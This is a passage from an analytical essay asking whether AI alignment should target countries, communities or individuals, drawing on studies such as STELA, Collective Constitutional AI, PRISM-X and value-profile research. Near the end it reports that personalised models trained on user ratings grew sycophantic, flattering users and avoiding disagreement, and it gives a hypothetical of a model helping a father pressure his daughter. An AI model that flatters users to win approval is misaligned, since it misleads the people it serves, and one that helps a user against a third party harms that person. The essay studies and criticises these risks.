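Combining categories produces more specific groups, such as "Catholic women under 30 without a degree" instead of "Catholics", but the groups quickly become small. Two sexes, four age groups, five religions and four levels of education make 160 combinations, so a poll of 5,000 people would contain about 31 people in each on average and hardly anyone in the rarer ones. Young Catholic women would still disagree about divorce, and the poll would include too few of them to measure how much.

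### A subculture in two languages

A community can give a word or a joke a meaning that can't be inferred from its members' demographics. Jirai, Japanese for "landmine", is an online subculture that began in Japan and spread to Chinese-speaking regions. It is associated with drug overdoses, eating disorders and self-harm. *JiraiBench* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can recognise these behaviours in 10,419 Chinese and 5,000 Japanese social media posts.

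Their most surprising result was that two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did better on Chinese posts when the instructions were in Japanese. Qwen's score for eating disorders rose from 0.47 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. In the version published in 2026, Xiao and colleagues conclude that cultural context can matter more than language, because Japanese instructions may call up what a model has learned about the subculture's origins.

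The evidence for that explanation is thin. Llama's improvements were tiny for two of the three behaviours, and the larger DeepSeek-V3 did worse with Japanese instructions on all three. With two example posts in the prompt, the small models scored better with Chinese instructions in five of six comparisons.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the community crosses a border. The researchers trained Qwen on 3,000 Chinese posts and tested it on Japanese ones. With Japanese instructions, its scores for the three behaviours rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.48–0.58. Some of this gain may come from learning how the annotators applied their labels. With Chinese instructions, the model scored lower on two of the three behaviours than it had before training. Still, a dataset organised by country would have placed these posts in two unrelated cultures and given researchers no reason to try the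 experiment.

JiraiBench tests whether a model understands a community, but it provides little evidence of what the community's members value. Six trained annotators labelled the posts, so the labels did not come from the subculture itself. Developers also should not want a model to endorse this community's practices. They still have a reason to make a chatbot understand the group's language without matching its norms, because it must interpret a Jirai post correctly to detect that the writer is in danger.

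AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with JiraiBench, call that benchmark an exploratory first step. A successor, *Can Large Language Models Resolve Semantic Discrepancy in Self-Destructive Subcultures?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), again uses Jirai to study expressions that models may misread. Other researchers have given community members a larger role. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test for healthcare chatbots in which community members contribute data and help domain experts decide what to evaluate and how to judge it.

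Developers could also build a community's perspective into a system. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a 2024 design that connects a general model to several small ones, each representing a demographic group, a culture or a set of values. A developer can add a small model for another community without retraining the general model, but still has to decide which communities to include.

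### Focus groups and their rules

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked 44 people in the United States how a chatbot should behave. They held eight 90-minute online focus groups with 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

The researchers asked experts on online abuse for themes that concerned each group. They had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on these themes, and selected examples that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive. Participants rated each conversation on a seven-point scale, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again. Two researchers then produced 38 rules by drafting them from participants' comments, merging similar ones and asking experts to check them against those comments.

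In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot said the engineer was ineligible after five years in industry. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it could not tell and suggested somewhere to get help. Similar comments led to rules against making assumptions about users.

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those published by three developers. A rule could belong to more than one category, so the figures are shares of all category labels in each set.

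| Category | Claude (2023) | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

The participants cared more than the developers about impartiality, context and admitting uncertainty. The low figure for harmlessness is harder to interpret, because the researchers had removed the most toxic conversations to protect participants, which gave them less reason to propose rules against toxic content. The Claude rules also covered catastrophic risks from AI, which participants were unlikely to think of during a short chat about scholarships.

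The discussions uncovered reasons that a survey would have missed. Women who reviewed an answer about the wage gap thought it was broadly accurate but objected that it left out women who cannot or do not want to have children. However, nobody trained a model on the rules, so the study cannot show whether they would make a chatbot better for these groups. Participants also did not write the rules or have to agree on them.

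STELA is less a community study than its description suggests. Bergman and colleagues define a community by relationships that give people a strong sense of collective identity, but they recruited strangers who met demographic criteria. A Southeast Asian group might include people of Vietnamese, Filipino and Thai descent who had never thought of themselves as one community. The researchers acknowledge that all four groups are large and varied.

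### A public writes a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most developed experiment with an assembled public, which went as far as training a model. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a model to prefer responses that follow them. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic collaborated on this experiment, in which members of the public supplied the principles.

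The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, offensive statements and requests they considered out of scope, such as a demand that AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

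Polis then looked for groups of people who had voted alike. It reduced everyone's votes to a position on a two-dimensional chart and divided the positions into clusters, which gave two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus,

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

the product, over the opinion groups g, of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723.

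*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but the formula is stricter. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it fails with a score of 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. With two groups, a statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agrees.

The objection does apply to minorities that the software doesn't detect as a separate opinion group, which may include a small minority with one distinctive concern. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each of two opinion groups and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily.

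The participants agreed on much. The researchers calculated a polarisation index for each statement, which is 0 when everybody votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25. This may partly reflect how general many of the statements were, since few people would vote against a statement that AI should be respectful.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.

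They also tested both models on OpinionQA. The model with the public constitution, which Americans had helped write, matched the opinions of every American political group less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, in line with the public's rules on impartiality.

This result separates matching people's views from matching how they want a chatbot to behave, two aims that population matching tends to combine. People can hold firm views on divorce and still want a chatbot to treat it even-handedly. A survey of their views on divorce would not reveal that preference.

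The researchers who ran the experiment had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The public also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the model had to decide. Participants voted and wrote statements but did not discuss them face to face, so they deliberated less than the STELA focus groups did.

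### Values that depend on the setting

All of these attempts begin by choosing a group of people, but a developer could instead begin with the setting where people will use the system. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that general surveys are poor guides because the values that matter to people vary with the application. They cite research that found unexpected trust in medical AI among some marginalised communities, and other research that found sharp differences between countries over military AI. A developer taking this approach would ask which values matter to the users of a specific application, such as a therapy chatbot or a homework tutor.

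Their own experiment tests a different part of the argument, that a model's answers depend on how people interact with it. They gave GPT-4o 72 two-option questions and asked it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. It either chose an option directly, reasoned before choosing, or wrote something longer, such as a blog post or a reply to a journalist. Its similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.60 for direct answers, 0.68 with reasoning and 0.65 in the longer pieces. The three formats ranked in the same order for the other countries.

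The differences are modest, and the margins of error overlap. The researchers also excluded from the comparison the 29% to 40% of longer pieces that took no clear side. The experiment shows that a score from a multiple-choice test may not carry over to ordinary use. It does not show that people's own values change between a clinic and a classroom, and it still uses countries as the units.

The case for settings is better on practical grounds. *Positive Alignment* discusses the related idea that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role. A hospital already has rules on confidentiality and consent, and patients of every religion expect its staff to follow them. A chatbot that schedules operations can adopt these rules without anyone working out what Catholics or Germans think. But people in the same setting may still disagree, as patients do about abortion or end-of-life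 care, and a general-purpose assistant has no single setting.

### The objection to groupism

Choosing smaller groups may not solve the problem of internal disagreement, though many people expect it to. In his 2002 article *Ethnicity without Groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker uses the word "groupism" for the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as separate, internally uniform blocks from which society is built. On Brubaker's view, a developer who replaces "German values" with "Turkish-German values" has made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

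In *Ethnicity without Groups*, Brubaker describes ethnicity, race and nation as ways of seeing the world rather than things in it. He does not deny that ethnicity matters, but suggests studying how people use categories, and how organisations and political projects turn a category into a group that acts together. A company that builds a "Latino model" and consults a few organisations about it can contribute to this process, because it gives those organisations a reason to speak as if Latinos had one set of values.

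The word "identity" can obscure how much a person shares with a group. Brubaker and Cooper argue in *Beyond "identity"* that the word means too much, too little or nothing at all. It can mean that a person selected a category on a form, feels attached to a group or shares its outlook. A survey establishes only that the person selected the category, but a developer who matches a user to the category's average assumes that the user shares the group's outlook.

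Research on migration offers a closer parallel. Nina Glick Schiller helped to develop the critique of methodological nationalism. *Beyond the ethnic lens*, which she later wrote with Çağlar and Guldbrandsen, argues that studying migrants mainly through their ethnic groups distorts the research and reinforces methodological nationalism. A scholar who describes a Nigerian in a small American city as a member of the Nigerian community is still using a nation-state to categorise someone who has left it.

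They drew attention instead to non-ethnic ways for migrants to settle and form ties in a new place, particularly through born-again Christianity. Glick Schiller and Çağlar, in *Towards a Comparative Theory of Locality in Migration Studies*, add that scholars who focus on nation-states and ethnic groups have neglected the influence of the city where migrants live. A chatbot that applies "Nigerian values" to a Nigerian user could overlook her church and her city, which may have influenced her more.

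Dividing a population also does not necessarily reduce disagreement. In the earlier example of country B, separating towns from villages removed nearly all the disagreement about divorce. Separating men from women instead would have replaced one misleading average of 5 with two if each sex had been equally divided. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) compare culture to a fractal, a shape that stays equally intricate however closely one looks. They recommend limiting a system to a defined context, and judging cultural alignment in individual interactions rather than as a property of the whole model.

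The charge of groupism is weaker against groups that people join or that deliberate. Members of a congregation can argue with its leaders or leave, but people cannot choose their age group. Discussion also reveals disagreement, as the women's comments on the wage gap did. The software in Collective Constitutional AI grouped people by their votes rather than by assigned identities. But its clustering method produces groups even when opinions vary smoothly, so developers should not mistake these clusters for communities either.

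### When one person's groups disagree

A hypothetical case shows how far this reply holds. Ana is a nurse from the Philippines who lives in Milan. She attends a Catholic parish that regards marriage as permanent and belongs to an online forum of Filipino women abroad who often advise each other to leave bad marriages. She asks a chatbot whether she should leave her husband.

Matching a Filipino Catholic nurse in Milan to identity categories doesn't settle which values an AI should follow when it helps her. Catholics, nurses and Filipinos have different average values, and an average of those averages may describe nobody. Few people would belong to all of her categories, and even they would differ, since some would be divorced and others not.

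The developer can learn a little more from Ana's communities, because she chose to stay in them. But she may go to the parish for its choir and the forum for its advice on visas, and joining a group is weak evidence that someone accepts its typical view on every subject. The setting helps if Ana is using her parish's chatbot, since she can expect it to explain Church teaching, but it helps much less if she asks a general assistant at home.

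The STELA results contain a milder version of the same problem. A Latina woman could have joined either the women's groups or the Latino groups. Each set of groups produced 21 category labels. Four of the women's labels concerned consideration for users, compared with none of the Latino groups', and two of the women's concerned helpfulness, compared with five of the Latino groups'. These numbers are small, and each group discussed different conversations. The differences are also ones of emphasis, so a chatbot could follow both sets of rules. If one group demanded advice and the other forbade it, a developer would need a way to rank them, which Bergman and colleagues leave to future work.

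An assembled public works best for Ana because she could take part as one person, without first deciding whether she is mainly a Catholic or a migrant. It might also produce a rule that suits her. Participants in both American projects wanted impartial answers. An impartial chatbot could explain the parish's view and the forum's, ask about her safety, and leave the decision to her. Some parishioners would still object that such an answer treats the permanence of marriage as an open question.

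The organisers must also decide who can take part. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI and STELA all lived in the United States, so both projects were still limited to one nation. An Italian version would include Ana only if it recruited residents rather than citizens, and the women in her forum who live in Dubai or Hong Kong would have no say either way.

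## Individuals as the unit

The women in Ana's forum who live in Dubai or Hong Kong could each tell a chatbot what they value without an invitation from an Italian assembly. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to answer to individual people rather than infer a person's values from their country, religion or community.

This proposal is easy to confuse with methodological individualism, a view about how social scientists should explain events. Max Weber made it a founding assumption of his sociology, and much of economics still relies on it. On this view, an explanation of a falling birth rate has to trace it to couples' choices about money, housing and careers, not to the spirit of a nation. The economist Mark Blaug objected that a strict version would rule out almost all of macroeconomics, since economists cannot reduce most of its claims to individual choices.

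The design proposal does not depend on that debate. Someone who believes that French schools gave French people their values can still think a chatbot should answer to its individual user, and someone who explains a divorce law entirely through legislators' votes can still want every chatbot in the country to follow it. The proposal is closer to normative individualism, the view that persons, not groups, are the ultimate objects of moral concern, although someone who accepts that view might still prefer one set of rules for all users.

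Developers could make individuals the unit by adapting a model to each user, training one model on the separate judgements of many people, or grouping people by their values regardless of where they live.

### Adapting to each user

Scholars who regard culture as a collective property would object that nobody can discover a culture by questioning one person. This objection shows that a chatbot needs cultural knowledge, but not that it should match the group's average. Suppose a user writes that she can't afford the wedding gift her brother expects. To advise her, the chatbot needs information about what a refusal would mean to her relatives, which her own opinion of the custom doesn't provide. But it can explain what her family will probably think without adopting the custom as a goal, and still let her values guide the advice.

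Personal adaptation was once hard to study because most early datasets of human feedback did not record who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to the person who gave it. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries answered questions about their background and values and described how an AI model should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them about their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four replies to each opening message. Researchers can use the data to study disagreements between individuals from the same country, which a national average would hide.

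Participants' backgrounds, including their region of birth, somewhat influenced what they talked about, but people of varied backgrounds contributed to each of the 22 topics the researchers identified. Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and these qualities averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 for importance. Participants were far more divided on the importance of value alignment itself, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. A developer who matched everyone's values would therefore give some people something they hardly care about. The participants all spoke English, though, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

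Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to test models trained on their earlier ratings. The 530 who returned lived in 52 countries. Each compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which: the original, one trained on everyone's combined ratings, one trained to adapt to each person, and one given a written description of the person in its instructions.

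The personalised version reads a short string of numbers before the user's message. For user *i* the string is

e_i = V · w_i,

where V is a bank of components that all users share, and w_i is the mix of components that best fits this person's past ratings. The training also has to prepare the model for strangers, so it minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L(user) + (1 − α) · L(generic).

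L(user) is the model's error in learning people's preferences when its input identifies each person, and L(generic) is its error when it treats everyone as the same unknown user.

| Version of the model | How often people chose its first reply | Average rating after the conversation, compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
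| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the whole pool. A person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points, and when participants ranked the four versions, the two trained ones did not differ significantly. The trained versions also wrote longer replies, which people tended to prefer. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised version kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled version's advantage shrank more.

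The written descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter replies. Replies based only on demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, earned an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when the description also summarised the person's preferences and 65 for the personalised version. The researchers expect written descriptions to work better in larger, more advanced models. They did not train a version for each country, so the experiment cannot show whether a national model would have done better. However, pooled ratings from people in many countries can serve an individual almost as well as that person's own past ratings, at least with the few conversations each person had contributed.

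This result also helps answer the objection that one default must still serve everyone who gives no information about themselves. A person who asks how to remove a wine stain has told the model nothing about their values. In PRISM-X's generic setting, the model answers such users with what it has learned from everybody, and the small gap between the pooled and personal versions suggests this need not be a poor substitute for personalization.

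But someone has to decide whose judgements to include. PRISM recruited 300 people each from the United States and Britain to represent those populations, and set quotas so that the other regions of the world would have similar numbers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a comparison of language models with European survey respondents, does not weight its data by population, because respondents from large countries would then dominate the results. If each person should count equally, those respondents should dominate. The objection about defaults therefore still applies. Personal adaptation makes the default matter less for people who use a model often, but a developer still has to decide whose judgements the default should reflect.

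### Predicting one person's values

A model that adapts to individuals has to infer most of a person's values from a few, because people are unlikely to answer 250 survey questions before asking a chatbot for advice. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well models do this. They turned 253 World Values Survey questions into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and recorded which ones matched each of 93,279 respondents' answers. They gave a model some of a person's statements and asked it to pick the same person's answers to 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people, using three different sets of questions.

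The coarse version of the test merges similar answers, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", and the fine version keeps them apart.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct, coarse answers | Correct, fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, told 31 demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, told 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
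| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| A small Llama model trained on survey data | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information cannot stand in for an individual's values. The GPT-4o results support this only weakly. Demographic facts worked better than statements on the fine-grained answers, and GPT-4o never did as well as guessing the world's most popular answer, which makes it a poor tool for comparing the two kinds of information.

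The models they trained give a fairer comparison. On coarse answers, a model trained on people's statements was right 73.5% of the time, and one trained on demographic facts 67.4%. Always choosing the most common answer gives 65.0%, so a person's other opinions improved on that guess by more than three times as much as the demographic facts did. The test combined all 31 demographic facts, so it does not isolate the contribution of country, but country can hardly be a good guide to an individual if all those facts together add so little.

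Geography still had some effect. When the researchers trained a separate model on each continent's respondents, every model except Oceania's, whose data came entirely from New Zealand, ranked first or second on people from its own continent. But of these models, the one trained on Europeans did best on Africans, and a model trained on respondents from everywhere equalled or beat the continental models in every region. A developer who wants to predict Africans' values should therefore collect African data, but these results give no reason to build a separate African model.

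Predictions about individuals also have a limit, because people are not perfectly consistent. In PRISM-X, a participant's ratings and ranking agreed on the best of four models only 69% of the time. GPT-4o, simulating a participant from their demographics and their own account of their values, picked their favourite 40% of the time when it read the real conversations, compared with 25% by chance.

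Another way to represent a person is to describe their values in words. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) uses a language model to read some of a person's ratings and write a short profile of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on data from other people, then uses the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. For example, the second model put a 92% probability on the answer that refusing a vaccine is moral when the profile stressed individual liberty, and 94% on the answer that it is immoral when the profile stressed the collective good.

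To compare profiles with other information, they measured how much each reduced the model's uncertainty:

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, g).

X is the item, Y is the person's rating of it, and g is the information the model has about the person. H is the average prediction error on people who were not in the training data, with confident mistakes penalized most. I is zero if g does not help the model predict ratings.

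The person's actual ratings were the most informative. Profiles kept more than 70% of that information in all four large datasets. Demographic facts generally added little, and the gain was usually not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, the collection of American polls, where many questions divide people by party and political affiliation was a strong predictor. Demographics can therefore be useful, but the useful fact here was a political commitment, which many people choose and which divides citizens of the same country.

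Sorensen and colleagues also make a moral argument for profiles. People do not choose where they are born, but they can reflect on their values and decide which ones to endorse. A profile is written in plain language, so the person it describes could read and correct it. Ana might write that she regards marriage as permanent but wants to hear the case against her own view, which averaging the views of Catholics or Filipinos would not reveal.

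### Learning from many separate judgements

A developer can also train one model for everyone on the choices of many individuals. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first asked whether models offer people enough to choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for help with public speaking or a gift idea, and picked the best of four replies to each. For most requests, three of the replies differed along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, one was more traditional, one more secular-rational and one balanced. The fourth was a model's default reply.

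The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on each axis, and scored 21 language models' answers to the same requests. People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each axis.

Part of the spread among people is probably due to chance. If the requests were divided evenly between the axes, each person made only about seven choices per axis. Someone who picked at random among the three scored replies would typically score about 0.15 from the middle. The models answered all the requests, so chance affected their scores less, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models.

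The five countries' distributions were strikingly similar. Chance cannot explain this similarity, because it largely averages out over 3,000 people. Zhang and colleagues also report that the map's dimensions did not explain variation between countries on these requests, although the same dimensions separate countries well when surveys ask about God, abortion or national pride. The researchers suggest that this is because their requests were everyday and non-political. If they are right, a developer who adjusts a model to national survey averages may be correcting for differences that hardly affect what people want from a travel recommendation or a wedding toast. The survey covered only five countries and 60 requests, so nationality could still matter in other countries or for other everyday requests.

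Because models give such uniform replies, it is hard to learn what individuals prefer from the replies they choose. Suppose a grieving user would like a reply that mentions her faith, but all four replies are secular. Her choice shows only which secular reply she dislikes least. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional reply. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on these more varied sets learned to favour whichever values the researchers were testing for, while models trained on the usual sets barely changed. The training experiments used a language model as the judge, so they show what models can learn from a dataset, but not whether real users would be happier.

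The team then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so the dataset shows when people disagree about the same replies.

Individual judgements still have to be combined after they are collected. If 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a grieving user and 40% prefer a religious one, ordinary training on the pooled choices will push the model towards the secular reply for everyone. This favours the majority, just as matching a country's most common answer does, but here it is a majority of the people the researchers recruited. A model can avoid this by asking the user what would help, although that means adapting to the individual user.

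### Value types that cross borders

Grouping people by their values is a compromise between a single default and a separate model for every user. It also offers another explanation for why national averages differ. Suppose every country has one type of person who gives divorce an 8 on the ten-point scale and another who gives it a 3. National averages would then differ with the mix of types, as they did with the share of graduates in the earlier example. A model matched to each user's type would suit everyone, but one matched to a national average would rate divorce somewhere between 3 and 8 and suit neither type.

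In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted about 95,000 respondents to the latest World Values Survey into five types based on their values. They converted answers to 242 survey questions into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and self-direction. They then grouped a sample of 20,000 respondents using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar people or groups, and gave everyone else the type of the most similar person in the sample. They describe countries as different mixtures of the five types.

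| Type | Share of respondents | How the paper describes it | Three strongest values the paper lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | Power, universalism, conformity |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Subdued on all ten values | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | Power, self-direction, universalism |
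| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | Universalism, tradition, conformity |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | Stimulation, power, self-direction |

The last two columns contradict each other for the Curious Idealists and the Driven Achievers, so the names are not very reliable. The Quiet Conformists may be grouped together partly because they tend to give moderate answers. The researchers also describe human values as a broad, connected landscape, so people near a boundary between types may resemble their neighbours across it more than they resemble the typical member of their own type.

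The finding that countries are mixtures of types is also less informative than it seems, because almost any division of people into five types would produce mixtures in dozens of countries. The two-type example works only because it assumes that members of a type agree wherever they live. Scholars who compare national culture to a gravitational field would expect a tradition-minded Swede to be more accepting of divorce than a tradition-minded Nigerian. If they are right, a developer would need to know both a person's type and their country.

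For a developer, it matters more whether a person's type predicts their judgements better than their country does. To compare the two, Sorensen and colleagues started with 100 written profiles and chose the few that best predicted people's ratings when each person was matched to the profile that fit them best. People matched to the same profile formed a cluster. In DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people in the United States and India had rated for safety, grouping people into two clusters predicted new ratings better than grouping them by country. One cluster tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups.

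This is the most direct evidence that grouping people by values can work better than grouping them by country, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers clustered people using their ratings of other conversations, whereas a company usually knows a user's country without asking. The result also comes from only 160 raters in two countries, and the clusters mainly separate strict raters from lenient ones. It is still unclear whether the same method would produce useful groups for advice about marriage or religion.

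People who share a value type have no common institutions through which they could claim a say in how a model treats them, even if the type predicts well.

### Errors, other people and privacy

A model that adapts to its user may learn to agree with the user's mistakes. In PRISM-X, both trained versions became more sycophantic, flattering users and avoiding disagreement. Their sycophancy scores rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and they also did more to build a relationship with the user. Among replies similar in length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a user rating 2.3 points higher. Within conversations, the model and the user each encouraged sycophancy in the other.

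The version trained on everybody's ratings had the same fault, so personal data alone cannot be the cause. Any developer who trains a model on what people like at the moment runs this risk. A country's survey answers don't reward flattery in this way, but matching them would reinforce whatever errors the majority makes. The objection still applies to treating a user's immediate approval as a measure of their values. It is weaker against a profile that users write or correct themselves, because they can ask the model to contradict them.

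Adapting to the user also leaves out people who are not in the conversation. Suppose a father asks how to pressure his adult daughter into leaving her job and marrying. A model that simply follows his values will help him, and she has no say. Following the country's average values would not reliably protect her either, since most people there might agree with him. She needs a limit on what the model will do, whatever the user values.

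*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) lists the benefits and risks of personalised language models and recommends a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements, so that users can adapt a model only within limits set by law and by its provider. The objection about third parties therefore defeats only unlimited personalisation. Countries still matter under this framework as jurisdictions, because their laws help determine what no user may demand.

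Adapting to individuals also requires private information. The statements that Jiang and colleagues used to predict people's values covered religion, politics and ethics, and they warn that someone could use such knowledge to manipulate people's political views. Participants in PRISM-X found it more acceptable for a company to learn from preferences people state or ratings they give (an average of 74 on a 100-point scale) than to infer values from chat history, demographics or psychological traits (53).

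Written profiles answer only part of this concern, by letting people decide what to reveal. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several different values could explain the same ratings, so a model that writes someone's profile may attribute to them a belief the person does not hold. The researchers suggest that clusters could reduce the need for individual profiles, since a company would have to store only the number of each person's cluster. But that number can still reveal someone's politics. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the researchers had not used political affiliation to form it.

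## How much of the variation in values countries and zones capture

Adapting a model to each user requires personal data, but if people in the same country mostly agreed about values, developers could adapt it to each country instead. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from surveys about whether people do agree. Akaliyski and colleagues regard nations as distinct cultural units, while other scholars, sometimes using the same surveys, find that most disagreement about values is within countries. Both can be right, because countries can differ in their average values even when people within each country disagree widely.

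### Reliable averages and unpredictable people

The between-country share is the fraction of all variation among individuals that comes from differences between country averages:

ρ = between-country variance / total variance.

ρ would be 1 if everyone within each country gave the same answer and countries differed, and 0 if every country had the same average.

Survey organisations interview only a sample, so some of the difference between two measured averages is luck. If n people answer in each country, the reliability of a country's average is

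nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the share of the variation among the measured averages that reflects real differences between countries.

Suppose that people's answers about divorce, on the ten-point scale, have a standard deviation of 2.5 points worldwide, and that ρ, the share of variance that lies between countries, is 0.10. With 1,000 respondents per country, the reliability of the national averages is about 99% (100 / 100.9). A second survey of different people would put the countries in almost the same order, so a scholar would be right to call national averages real and stable.

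Now take two countries whose averages lie two between-country standard deviations apart. This is a large gap, roughly that between a country that scores higher than five-sixths of all countries and one that scores lower than five-sixths of them. The between-country standard deviation is √0.10 × 2.5, or 0.79 points, so the averages might be 5.8 and 4.2. Within each country the standard deviation is √0.90 × 2.5, or 2.37 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the probability that a random person from the lower-scoring country gives a higher answer than a random person from the other is

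Φ(−1.58 / (√2 × 2.37)) = Φ(−0.47) ≈ 0.32,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Anyone who guesses which of two people favours divorce more from their countries alone will be wrong about a third of the time. A scholar who calls country a poor guide to individuals is therefore correct about the same data.

| Between-country share | Reliability of an average of 1,000 people | Chance that the person from the lower-scoring country scores higher | Reduction in typical error from knowing a person's country |
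|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97.7% | 39% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 32% | 5% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 24% | 11% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 12% | 23% |

Interviewing more people raises the reliability but does not change the last two columns. A survey of a million people per country would measure each national average almost perfectly, but the guess about two individuals would still be wrong 32% of the time when ρ is 0.10.

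A country's average is less reliable when the sample is small. With nine testers per country, as in the earlier example of an evaluation panel, and ρ at 0.10, its reliability would be only 50%.

The formula also produces the figure of about 80% in the earlier example of random towns, where ρ was 0.04 and n was 100.

### What surveys of values find

In practice, the share depends on what researchers measure. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined which values people consider most important, using three datasets that measure values differently: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey (WVS) respondents in 62 countries.

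They found more agreement than disagreement across countries and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity seemed well suited to measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

Fischer and Schwartz also considered two ways the surveys could have hidden real differences between countries, but neither explained the results. People may judge themselves against their neighbours, so an obedient person in a very obedient country may describe herself as average. Populations may also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale.

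On this evidence, knowing a user's country would help a developer most when a request concerns obedience to parents or respect for rules. But people who agree on abstract values can still disagree about many practical questions. For example, two people who both put close relationships first may disagree about whether a friend should leave her husband.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman's *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) combined 558 studies of Hofstede's four cultural dimensions: acceptance of unequal power (power distance), individualism, preference for competition over care (masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Its much-quoted estimate is that only 16% to 21% of the variation lies between countries and the rest lies within them.

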